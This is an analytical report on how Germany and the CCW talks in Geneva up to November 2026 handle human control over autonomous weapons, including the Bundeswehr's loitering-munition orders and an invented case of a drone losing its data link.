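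Ralf Stegner, an SPD politician who chairs the Bundestag's subcommittee on arms control, takes a position between the two. He sees an effort but "not yet the gold standard", and thinks Germany should set a good example. Defence minister Boris Pistorius is also a member of the SPD.

### The constitution and international law

Marxsen considers what international law and the German constitution require of autonomous weapons. He argues that the Bundeswehr intends to use weapons with autonomous capabilities while fundamental questions about AI in weapons are still unresolved. States have failed to ban fully autonomous weapons or to agree on a convention regulating AI in other weapons. He concludes that Germany must work hard for international regulation.

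On 12 November 2026, the Bundestag rejected a motion by the Left party that would have required the government to seek a protocol with specific prohibitions, according to Berliner Zeitung.

Limits can also come from Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. Article 25 makes the general rules of international law part of federal law and places them above ordinary statutes. A ministry regulation such as the AI concept therefore cannot permit an indiscriminate attack. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it.

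In 2006, in the best-known judgement on dignity and military force, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have treated the innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. The wording resembles the argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity by reducing people to objects.

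The judgement supports that argument less than it seems to. The court was not ruling on war, and it saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane carrying only hijackers, since they had created the danger and could end it. An enemy conscript's position differs from both a hijacker's and an uninvolved passenger's. The reasoning would more easily protect a civilian whom a weapon might misidentify as a fighter, if a court applied it to armed conflict at all.

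If a court ruled that dignity forbids letting software select people as targets, the ministry would have to change its concept, which does not exclude people as a type of target. The limit would bind the Bundeswehr whether or not Russia or the United States accepted a similar one. Supporters of a ban would see this as its advantage, while those who fear falling behind an enemy would consider it the main defect.

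### An ethics group for a combat aircraft

German engineers and officials had discussed control over a particular weapon, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), some years before the AI concept. France, Germany and Spain planned FCAS as a crewed fighter that would fly with drones and share data with them. In 2019 Airbus, the main German contractor, and the Fraunhofer institute FKIE, which does defence research, founded a working group on the responsible use of new technologies for the German part of the project. They invited people from the ministries, universities and think tanks.

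The idea was to discuss ethics while engineers could still change the design. This makes sense because much of a pilot's control depends on choices that engineers make years earlier. If software combines data from several drones and shows the pilot only a red symbol, she can approve or refuse the target but cannot judge it. She could judge it if the software also showed her the image, when it was taken and the reasons for doubt. Airbus engineers reviewed planned uses of AI, such as target recognition, using a checklist for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group had written mainly for civilian systems.

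The group was limited as an adviser because Airbus hoped to build the aircraft and had a commercial interest in showing that responsible use was possible. The group could suggest a better display, but it was badly placed to conclude that nobody should build the system. It had no mandate from parliament, and no government had to answer its advice. France and Spain did not have to follow a German forum, and in 2021 the three governments had still not agreed on how far the system might act on its own.

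The Dutch councils and the French committee also had soldiers or officials among their members, but no manufacturer founded them. Unlike the FCAS group, they had no direct access to the people designing the weapon.

The public text of the AI concept still gives no outside ethics body the right to examine a weapon or publish an objection. BMVg provides for a council of chief AI officers from the ministry and the armed forces. The council will set principles for using AI, and will enable and coordinate its responsible use.

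### What the German public wants

The Bundeswehr needs the Bundestag's approval for armed missions abroad, so public opinion matters more to it than to many other armies. In *Die Einschläge kommen näher*, Masuhr and Schaal (2026) examined the conditions under which Germans accept military AI. Both work at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, and GIDS, a defence institute linked to the Bundeswehr, published their study.

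The polling company Civey surveyed adults online in three waves between August and December 2025. The nationwide sample had 2,500 respondents, and Civey weighted the answers to match the population. The published figures exclude separate samples from Hamburg and its surroundings and have a stated margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Are Germany's own military AI systems important? | Just over half agree; fewer than 20% disagree |
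| Should Germany ban AI in weapons in principle? | About a quarter say yes |
| Should protecting soldiers' lives take priority over concerns about autonomous systems? | 76% agree; 4% disagree |
| Should people keep control over AI systems? | 87% agree |
| What do you think of autonomous weapons such as drones? | 41% against; 27% in favour |
| Must it be possible to trace how an AI reached a decision? | 73% agree |

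When the question about autonomous weapons explicitly mentioned lethal decisions, opposition rose by about ten points to roughly half, and support fell by about ten points to around one in six. The same people seem to distrust AI more in other areas too as the stakes rise. About 49 per cent approve of using it to help with medical diagnosis, but 43 per cent take a negative view of letting it decide about life support.

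Masuhr and Schaal see a paradox in the two largest majorities. The public wants autonomy to protect soldiers as far as possible, but also as much control as possible over that autonomy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63 per cent must have agreed with both statements.

The two wishes conflict less often than these figures suggest. A robot that carries wounded soldiers out of a trench by itself protects lives without choosing a target. A remotely controlled drone keeps its operator away from the front while a person still decides whom it attacks. The wishes do conflict when approval would come too late or the operator cannot reach the weapon. Marc Wietfeld argues in Sonnewald's report that more autonomy protects the troops. That may be true in such cases, but Wietfeld, a former soldier, has a commercial interest in the claim because his company, ARX Robotics, makes armed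 ground robots.

The survey did not make respondents choose between the two goals, so nobody had to say how many more soldiers' deaths they would accept to have a person approve each attack. The question about soldiers' lives also left out civilians, and Masuhr and Schaal themselves call for research on this. Nearly everyone wants to protect their own side's soldiers when the question mentions no harm to anyone else.

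The survey also did not define "control". Some of the 87 per cent may want a person to trigger each attack, while others may accept, as the ministry does, a commander setting the area and the rules. Two other polls the study cites suggest many Germans want a person to decide. In one, 81 per cent favoured clear final human responsibility. In the other, 47 per cent preferred human decisions and 33 per cent favoured AI systems.

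Masuhr and Schaal recommend that the Bundeswehr explain its use of AI much better. They welcome the concept's publication as a step in the right direction, but want the ministry to show publicly how it puts human control into practice, including in borderline cases. They also think that focusing on the moment of decision is too simple and that responsibility should cover the whole life of a weapon, from planning and purchase to training.

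Better explanations might not increase support, though. Someone who wants human control and assumes this means a soldier approves each strike would learn from the concept that it does not. The ministry might lose some support by saying so plainly, but it cannot count people as supporters of a rule they have not understood.

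## The Geneva talks up to November 2026

Germany wants an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and, like France and the Netherlands, has sought one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. The convention's 128 parties, who decide by consensus, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a non-binding text about human control. In November the parties allowed two more years to turn the text into an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

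### The guiding principles and the Red Cross position

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines. States should review new weapons, protect them against hacking and theft, and avoid describing them as if they were human. The principles are vaguer about control, referring to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, depending on the operation and on what the weapon can do. The American, British, French and German armed forces can all accept this because it does not require them to change anything.

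The ICRC proposed much firmer rules in May 2021. It wanted to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the types of target and on where, for how long and on what scale armed forces could use them, for example only where there are no civilians. It also wanted a person to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

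The ICRC's reasons for opposing autonomous weapons that target people are largely practical. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces or criminals might also use them. A government can therefore accept this reasoning without taking a view on the argument from dignity.

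### Two tiers

The "two-tier" approach would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Germany support it, and Spain said in September 2026 that all delegations had come to welcome it, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

But its supporters disagree about which weapons to ban. The ICRC's proposal would ban a munition that searches for and attacks soldiers inside an area chosen by a commander, while Germany would only regulate it. In the critical commentary *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, Fersen (2026) reports that the German government considers AI-supported loitering munitions necessary for credible deterrence.

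The CCW's 2021 review conference reaffirmed the guiding principles and sent the unresolved issues back to the experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, complained that some countries had misused the consensus rule to block change.

### Three years of drafts

In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for thirty days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a "rolling text".

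The November 2024 version included a ban on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked what this phrase required and whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. The Dutch councils had accepted this kind of indirect control in 2015 with their concept of the "wider loop".

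The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have required states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The chair's July 2026 draft omitted that restriction, so some of the weakening came well before the final session.

The July draft was still fairly demanding. According to the ICRC, it included a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and listed four measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. The ICRC urged states to keep these provisions and add a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people.

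On 25 August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, renewed their joint appeal for a treaty. They called the November review conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties, had by then said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

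### The last two days in September

The final session began on 31 August. That Thursday, the chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on manufacturing. He explained, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations refused "shall" because it implied a treaty, while he thought "should" might weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal but kept working on the draft. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

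More deletions followed before the group reached consensus in the night of 4 to 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) and statements by delegations a week later identify the main losses:

- every reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit
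- the references to the design and development of weapons
- legal reviews after somebody modifies a weapon
- human authorisation of material changes to a weapon's mission or targets
- the reference to ethical considerations.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, also describes opposition from both and adds that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes but did not name them. None of these accounts identifies which state asked for each deletion.

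The objecting states had some arguments. The chair acknowledged on the Thursday that some delegations did not regard predictability and the related terms as agreed legal language. The United States said the group had run out of time on the question of when to review modified weapons. Russia considers human control important but wants each state to choose its form. Still, "reliable" and "traceable" are two of the Pentagon's five principles for military AI, so any American objection to these words is very unlikely to have been that armies cannot work with them.

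### What the September text asks of people

The central phrase of the final text is "control and human judgment". The change in word order may matter, because the earlier phrase, "human judgement and control", required both to be human, while the new one clearly requires this only of judgment. Many delegations still read the phrase as meaning human control, and France said the text reaffirmed that people exercise control over these weapons. But the United States can also accept this wording more easily, because it has long preferred "judgment" to "control".

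Italy said that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which largely answers the chair's question from 2025. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. This reading fits the Dutch councils' wider loop, but the councils also wanted the weapon's effects to be predictable. On this point, the chair's summary requires only that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

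The table compares the September text with what the ethics bodies and the ICRC want.

| Requirement | Who wants it | The September text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons nobody can control | The Dutch councils, the French committee and the ICRC | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but no separate ban on unpredictable ones | Softened |
| Limits on target, area and time | The same three, though the French and Dutch set no maximum | Some basic measures for keeping control; no restriction to targets that are military by nature | Softened |
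| Ability to intervene | The ICRC; the European Group for autonomous technology in general; the Dutch councils in part | Control may be indirect, and delegations mention no general duty to be able to stop an attack | Apparently left out |
| Named responsibility | The Dutch councils and the French committee; the German Ethics Council's general theory points the same way | Accountability cannot pass to a machine, but the reference to traceability is gone | Accepted in principle, softened in practice |
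| Protection of people as targets | The ICRC and those who argue from dignity, but not the Dutch councils or the French committee | No ban | Left out |

States could easily accept the principle of responsibility because they had already endorsed it in 2019. But without a duty to make weapons traceable, investigators may be unable to establish which person is responsible for an attack.

The lack of a rule on changes to the mission should concern France most, because its ethics committee relies on such a rule to distinguish SALA from SALIA. After the session, France acknowledged that limits on such changes were among the points that still needed work. Even so, it saw "clear prohibitions" in the text, while Brazil thought the prohibitions had been diluted and Cuba regretted that states had deleted some.

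The ICRC's delegate welcomed the agreement on control and accountability but said that the text mostly restated general rules of law and gave developers and soldiers too little specific guidance. This seems fair, since even the text's supporters described it as a starting point, and The Straits Times quotes Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, as saying that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

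### The review conference in November

At the preparatory meeting a week after the session, the ICRC's delegate said that the experts had completed their mandate. States now had to write the instrument itself. Brazil, on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria, on behalf of the African parties, had already called for negotiations. Germany called the September text an "excellent result" and looked forward to more work on an instrument, but did not ask for a negotiating mandate in its statement. France would have accepted one but was prepared to settle for less if others could not agree.

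Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol in their joint appeal, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). A call for negotiations had received the support of 163 states in October in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

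Presse Augsburg reports that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the minority that opposed formal negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's Swiss president as saying that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties therefore agreed in the early hours of 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week.

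Observers disagreed about how much this achieved. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), although Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts are to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. But the parties must again agree by consensus, so any one government can block a treaty in 2028, including one that could not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026.

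### Whether to negotiate elsewhere

The precedent for supporters of a treaty is the Ottawa Convention, which willing states negotiated outside the CCW after it failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. More than 160 states have since ratified the convention. In a similar process, states could restore the provisions they lost in September, including the rules on predictability, without needing Russia or the United States to agree.

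Austria is considering talks elsewhere. George-Wilhelm Gallhofer, who led its delegation in Geneva, told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung that Austria must now examine the next steps with other "progressive" states. He doubted that diplomacy, on its present path, could keep up with the weapons. According to Presse Augsburg's summary of the newspaper's report, no state has yet officially launched such talks.

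The German foreign office opposes negotiating a treaty in another forum. It expects that the leading military and technological powers would stay away and that a treaty without them would have little effect. The Dutch cabinet made a similar argument in 2022. The SPD politician Ralf Stegner thinks another forum is worth considering if states want a quick result, and that the prospect could put pressure on those blocking negotiations in Geneva.

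Some governments that want a treaty also prefer to keep the talks in Geneva. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. Singapore, which is more cautious about a treaty, argued that binding rules would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join.

The experience with mines supports both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa Convention, yet the treaty led many other countries to destroy their stocks of mines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia. Governments that feel threatened may be just as unwilling to give up autonomous drones, particularly if their enemy keeps them. It is also easier to recognise a mine than to tell from the outside whether a drone selects its own targets.

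Even without the great powers, a treaty could bind the countries that buy, export or supply parts for these weapons. Its value would depend on what the willing states agreed to ban. France and Germany would probably stay out of a treaty that banned all autonomous weapons aimed at people, as the ICRC wants, because their current rules do not rule out such weapons. They could keep their current plans and still join a treaty that banned only weapons beyond human control.

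## One case: a drone that loses its data link

The text that states agreed on in Geneva in September 2026 apparently contains no general duty to be able to stop an attack. Earlier that year, Germany had ordered thousands of attack drones, some of which can reportedly strike a target after losing contact with their operators. In November, the press disclosed an opinion by the Bundestag's Research Service, which advises members of parliament. The service doubts that this capability leaves people enough control.

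### The German orders

The Bundestag's budget committee approved the first orders for two loitering munitions, the HX-2 and the Virtus, on 25 February 2026. According to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, Helsing received about €270 million for 4,300 HX-2 drones and Stark Defence the same amount for 2,200 Virtus drones. An HX-2 therefore costs roughly €63,000, so a commander can afford to launch dozens at once.

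The defence ministry had wanted contracts that could grow to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, according to DroneXL (2026). The committee capped each contract at €1 billion and reserved the right to approve anything beyond that, as reported in Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). These limits apply to spending, not to how soldiers may use the drones.

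Rheinmetall followed in April with a €300 million contract for its FV-014, according to Shephard Media's *Bundeswehr launches loitering munition spending spree with $2.16 billion unassigned*. According to DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*, the ministry said it was using three manufacturers because one might fail to reach series production and because drones with different abilities give commanders more options. The German armoured brigade in Lithuania is to receive the weapons first, from 2027. Berliner Zeitung reports that the army first tried out such drones in a tactical exercise there in November.

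It is less clear what the drones can do without a link. On its *HX-2* product page, Helsing advertises an ability to "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal" and promises that a human operator stays "in or on the loop for all critical decisions". Both claims can be true only if the operator makes every critical decision before the signal fails.

That may be how Helsing means it. Calibre Defence reports that the HX-2 can follow a target through the final approach when jamming disrupts the link, and that its software can also detect and classify objects by itself. Helsing could technically let the software decide to attack, but leaves that decision to people for ethical reasons. A Ukrainian crew that flies the drone told DW they normally steer it towards a target reconnaissance pilots have shown them.

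"Re-identify" fits this practice, because the drone only has to find a tank that somebody has already chosen. "Search for" could also mean that the drone looks for any tank in an area and attacks the first one it recognises. Presse Augsburg writes that some of the drones Germany has ordered are supposed to attack at high speed without a data link, but does not specify which ones or who will have chosen the target.

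### The Research Service's opinion

The Süddeutsche Zeitung obtained the opinion before the Research Service published it. Ismar, in *Bundestagsgutachten sieht Bedenken bei „Kamikazedrohnen“*, quotes one sentence from it, which describes autonomous weapons as "a particular challenge" for human control if they have no continuous data link or the link fails for technical reasons. The other public information comes from newspaper summaries, so the opinion's conclusions are better known than its legal argument.

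According to these summaries, someone must be able to intervene during the mission even after a soldier has defined the target and launched the weapon, because civilians may enter the danger area or it may become clear that many people will die. The Research Service therefore thinks that humanitarian law allows missions in which no one can intervene only in very limited circumstances, such as in remote desert areas or on the high seas.

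Natali Gbele, an international lawyer at the University of Munich, takes a similar view in HeadTopics' *Kamikazedrohnen*, a repost of a report by the Bavarian broadcaster BR. She argues that the law requires soldiers to exercise discretion in every situation of an attack. Choosing a target at the start does not meet this requirement, because much can change before the drone arrives.

This is better read as meaning that the need to be able to intervene grows with the time between the last human decision and the strike, and with how much the weapon still has to decide by itself. A requirement that somebody be able to intervene until the moment of impact would also rule out artillery, because nobody can recall a shell. A drone that loses its link ten seconds before hitting a tank its operator has chosen is much like a guided missile, unlike a drone that loses its link with an hour of searching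 left.

The ministry repeated to BR that the Bundeswehr forgoes fully autonomous weapons and that people remain in command of other AI weapons "without gaps". *Německá armáda testuje zbraně řízené umělou inteligencí*, e15's Czech account of the same report, gives the ministry's position that people keep full control of these systems. Neither account explains what happens when the link fails. The ministry can deny that this leaves a gap only by treating the decision to launch as enough human control, and the Research Service considers that decision insufficient.

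Nicole Gohlke, a member of parliament for the Left party, accused the government of knowingly accepting violations of international law. She demanded that the defence minister explain whether people can control the three manufacturers' drones until impact. Buying the drones is not in itself a violation, since commanders could restrict their use to when the link is working or to the sea. But the brigade that will get them first is stationed in a country with villages, farms and public roads, and a Russian army would certainly try to jam the link.

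### From launch to impact

In this invented case, a commander in Lithuania sends a loitering munition to attack tanks in an area of ten square kilometres, with a forty-minute limit. The instructions allow it to continue if it loses contact.

| Stage | What a person knows | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch: the commander sets the target type, area and time | Reconnaissance images, the usual traffic, the drone's test results | Everything, including whether to launch |
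| Minutes 0 to 15: the drone searches with a working link | What its camera shows | The target and the area, or the operator can end the mission |
| Minute 15: jamming cuts the link | The last image and the time remaining | Nothing about this drone |
| Minute 25: the drone recognises a tank beside a road and turns towards it | That it is probably still searching | Nothing |
| Minute 26: a bus full of evacuees stops next to the tank | Perhaps that the bus is there, if a patrol reports it | Nothing |
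| After the strike | The settings, the last transmission and whatever can be seen at the site | Whether to launch the next drone with the same settings |

The drone has worked correctly, because the vehicle is a tank and is inside the area. If a patrol reports the bus by radio, the commander knows that the attack may have become unlawful but still cannot cancel it. The commander also could not cancel it if the tank's crew climbed out with their hands raised. After minute 15, only the drone's software could break off the attack, and it would have to recognise the gesture to do so.

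The commander's most important choice is therefore what the drone should do when the link fails. It could fly home or destroy itself, which would protect the people on the bus. But an enemy with a good jammer could then disable every drone, and resistance to jamming is one of the reasons for buying them. The drone could instead continue only if an operator had already confirmed a particular tank, which would preserve most of the military benefit when the jamming starts late, close to the target. Letting the drone search for new targets would preserve the most benefit, but it is the only one of these settings under which nobody sees the vehicle that the drone attacks.

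### How often the drone would be wrong

In the case above, the drone found a real tank. How often it would do so depends on its software and on what else is in the area. The figures below are invented too.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are in the area and 20 of them are tanks. The software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. Drones that examined every vehicle once would select:

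- 0.95 × 20 = 19 tanks
- 0.01 × 980 = 9.8 other vehicles

They would make about 29 selections, of which 34 per cent (9.8 ÷ 28.8) would be wrong. Each drone can attack only once, so one that strikes the first match it finds has about a one in three chance of hitting the wrong vehicle. The chance is this high because the 1 per cent error rate applies to 980 vehicles, while the 95 per cent detection rate applies to only 20.

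A commander can change this result without modifying the software. Suppose scouts have seen 18 of the tanks in a wood that contains only 42 other vehicles, and five more vehicles a minute pass through it on a road.

| Area and time | Tanks | Other vehicles | Tanks selected | Others selected | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole area | 20 | 980 | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| The wood, at launch | 18 | 42 | 17.1 | 0.4 | 2% |
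| The wood, over 10 minutes | 18 | 92 | 17.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| The wood, over 90 minutes | 18 | 492 | 17.1 | 4.9 | 22% |
| A town with two tanks | 2 | 998 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 84% |

Limiting the search to the wood lowers the share of wrong targets from a third to about one in forty. Letting the drones search for ninety minutes, the Virtus's maximum flight time according to STARK (2026), undoes most of that improvement. In the town, more than four out of five selections would be wrong with the same software.

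The risk of error can rise more over time than the table shows, because a circling drone may look at the same lorry repeatedly. If each look carried an independent 1 per cent risk of error, the risk of at least one error in ten looks would be nearly 10 per cent. Real errors are not fully independent, because a lorry that resembles a tank will tend to resemble one every time, so the true risk would lie between 1 and 10 per cent.

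The calculation leaves out several other things. Some of the "other vehicles" would be army lorries, which a commander may lawfully attack even if nobody ordered an attack on them. Some of the tanks would be wrecks. DW's crew said the HX-2 cannot yet tell whether a target is already destroyed, and people may be recovering the wounded near a wreck. The error rate will also change with snow, camouflage and decoys. If it rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the drones would select 49 other vehicles in the whole area, and 72 per cent of their selections would be wrong.

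The published performance figure does not help with any of this. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, put the HX-2's probability of destroying its target in tests above 90 per cent. That figure measures only whether the drone hits what it aims at, so a drone that wrongly selected a bus would be just as likely to hit it.

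There is similar confusion about Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to propose targets in Gaza. Critics and whistleblowers say its error rate is up to 10 per cent, which the army disputes. The figure means little without knowing whether a tenth of the proposed targets were wrong or the software wrongly flagged a tenth of the people it assessed. In the second case, nearly all of its proposals could be wrong if only a few of those people were fighters.

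### What each standard would decide

The table shows whether each standard would allow the drone in this hypothetical case to continue after its link fails and attack a tank that nobody has confirmed.

| Standard | May it attack? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch councils, 2015 | Not here | A commander must expect traffic on a public road |
| Dutch councils, 2021 | Probably not | Operators should be able to watch and intervene |
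| French Defence Ethics Committee, 2021 | Yes, if the framework provides for it | The drone keeps to its last orders |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, if the weapon passed its reviews | It stays within the intended area and time |
| British policy | No definite answer | Involvement depends on the context |
| German AI concept, 2026 | Probably yes | People set the target type, area and time |
| Bundestag Research Service, 2026 | No | Nobody can intervene, and the area is not remote |
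| German Ethics Council's theory (inference only) | No definite answer | Whether the commander could have foreseen the bus |

The Dutch councils of 2015 regard a careful decision before launch as control, and the Research Service does not. Even so, they would allow such a weapon in almost the same places, since both would accept it over the open sea and keep it away from a Lithuanian road. Their disagreement would matter on land that is temporarily empty. If the army had evacuated the villages and closed the road, the councils could accept the launch, but it is uncertain whether the Research Service would treat the area like a desert.

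The Dutch verdict for 2021 is less certain because the councils wanted a weapon to shut itself down after a malfunction, and it is not clear whether jamming counts as one. If it does, the drone has to stop at minute 15.

France's committee addressed lost contact directly, and its position supports continuing the attack, because the last framework the drone received included an instruction to continue. The bus would change this only if the commander had written an exception into the framework, such as breaking off when other vehicles are within 100 metres of the target, and the software could apply it.

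Under the American directive, the drone's classification depends largely on whether an operator "selected" the tank. If an operator had confirmed it at minute 14, the drone would count as semi-autonomous in this attack. Since nobody did, it is acting as an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review or a waiver. Officials might disagree even about this, because an operator may also select a group of targets, and "the tanks in this wood" could arguably count as one. Once the weapon has approval, any objection would have to be based on the law of war or on the claim that allowing forty minutes near a road was not an appropriate use of judgment.

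Under British policy too, people could argue whether the limits set before launch were enough, and the ministry has published no test for deciding this.

The German AI concept comes closest to allowing the attack on the grounds that the link is jammed. It calls for human interaction only "whenever possible", and interaction is impossible without the link. Enemy jamming therefore loosens the requirement on German soldiers, which can hardly be what the ministry intended. The concept's requirement that weapons be reliable and predictable is a stronger objection to the attack. A commander who expects a third of the drone's target selections to be wrong could not reasonably call it reliable in that area, though the error tolerances are not public.

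The Ethics Council's general theory suggests that the commander is responsible for what happens to the bus if he could have foreseen that a bus might be on an open road. The theory does not clearly require that anyone be able to stop the drone.

Confirming the tank before the link fails would make the case easier under nearly every standard, because a person would have judged the actual target. It would not protect the bus, which arrives afterwards. Confirmation also takes time, and Frank Sauer considers Lavender a failure because people had only seconds to approve dozens of targets.

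None of these texts fully settles who would be responsible for deaths on the bus. Members of the AfD, a far-right party, asked the German government (Bundesregierung) who is responsible under international law if an autonomous system attacks civilian targets because of a software error. The government replied in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026) that a legal assessment is possible only case by case. Courts have to look at individual cases, but the government could have named the kinds of people who might be liable, such as a commander who launched the drone near a busy road or an official who approved software that nobody had tested in snow.

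### Reports from Ukraine

Two reports from 2026 suggest that drones in Ukraine have already killed people whom no operator chose. The evidence for both is thin.

In an interview with the Austrian magazine *trend*, the interviewer says that a Russian drone with "edge AI", meaning software that runs on the drone itself, chose a target and killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The claim appears only in the interviewer's question, without a date or a source. It is unclear who the three people were, whether the drone had a data link, and how anyone knows that the software chose them.

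Benedikt Bussmann, the ethicist who gave the interview, did not dispute the account but added no evidence for it. He is a former German officer who had just moved to Rheinmetall, one of the three companies supplying Germany's drones. He would hold people responsible for sending out a system they know they cannot fully control, and would also work out separate responsibilities for everyone else involved. Under the first principle, a commander who launches a drone into heavy jamming could not use the lost link as an excuse.

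In the other report, which the Swiss broadcaster SRF attributes to *New Scientist*, a hand-launched Ukrainian drone flew to the front alone and killed Russian soldiers there without an order to fire. The source is at least identified as a drone expert in the Ukrainian army. But Ukraine may want its enemy and its foreign backers to believe that its technology is advanced, and SRF mentions no independent confirmation.

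Markus Christen, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, told SRF that he sees such drones as a further step rather than a turning point. He points to mines and to artillery shells that pick out a tank only in flight. He also recalls UN reports from some years ago that a Turkish drone had killed autonomously in Libya, though it never became quite clear what had happened.

This kind of uncertainty will probably persist. To someone on the ground, a drone that chose its own target looks the same as one with a pilot. A record of when the link failed and when the software selected its target would show the difference, but a loitering munition destroys itself and any record on board, and without a link it cannot transmit the record first. In the invented case, the record that the German AI concept requires would end at minute 15, ten minutes before the drone chose the tank.
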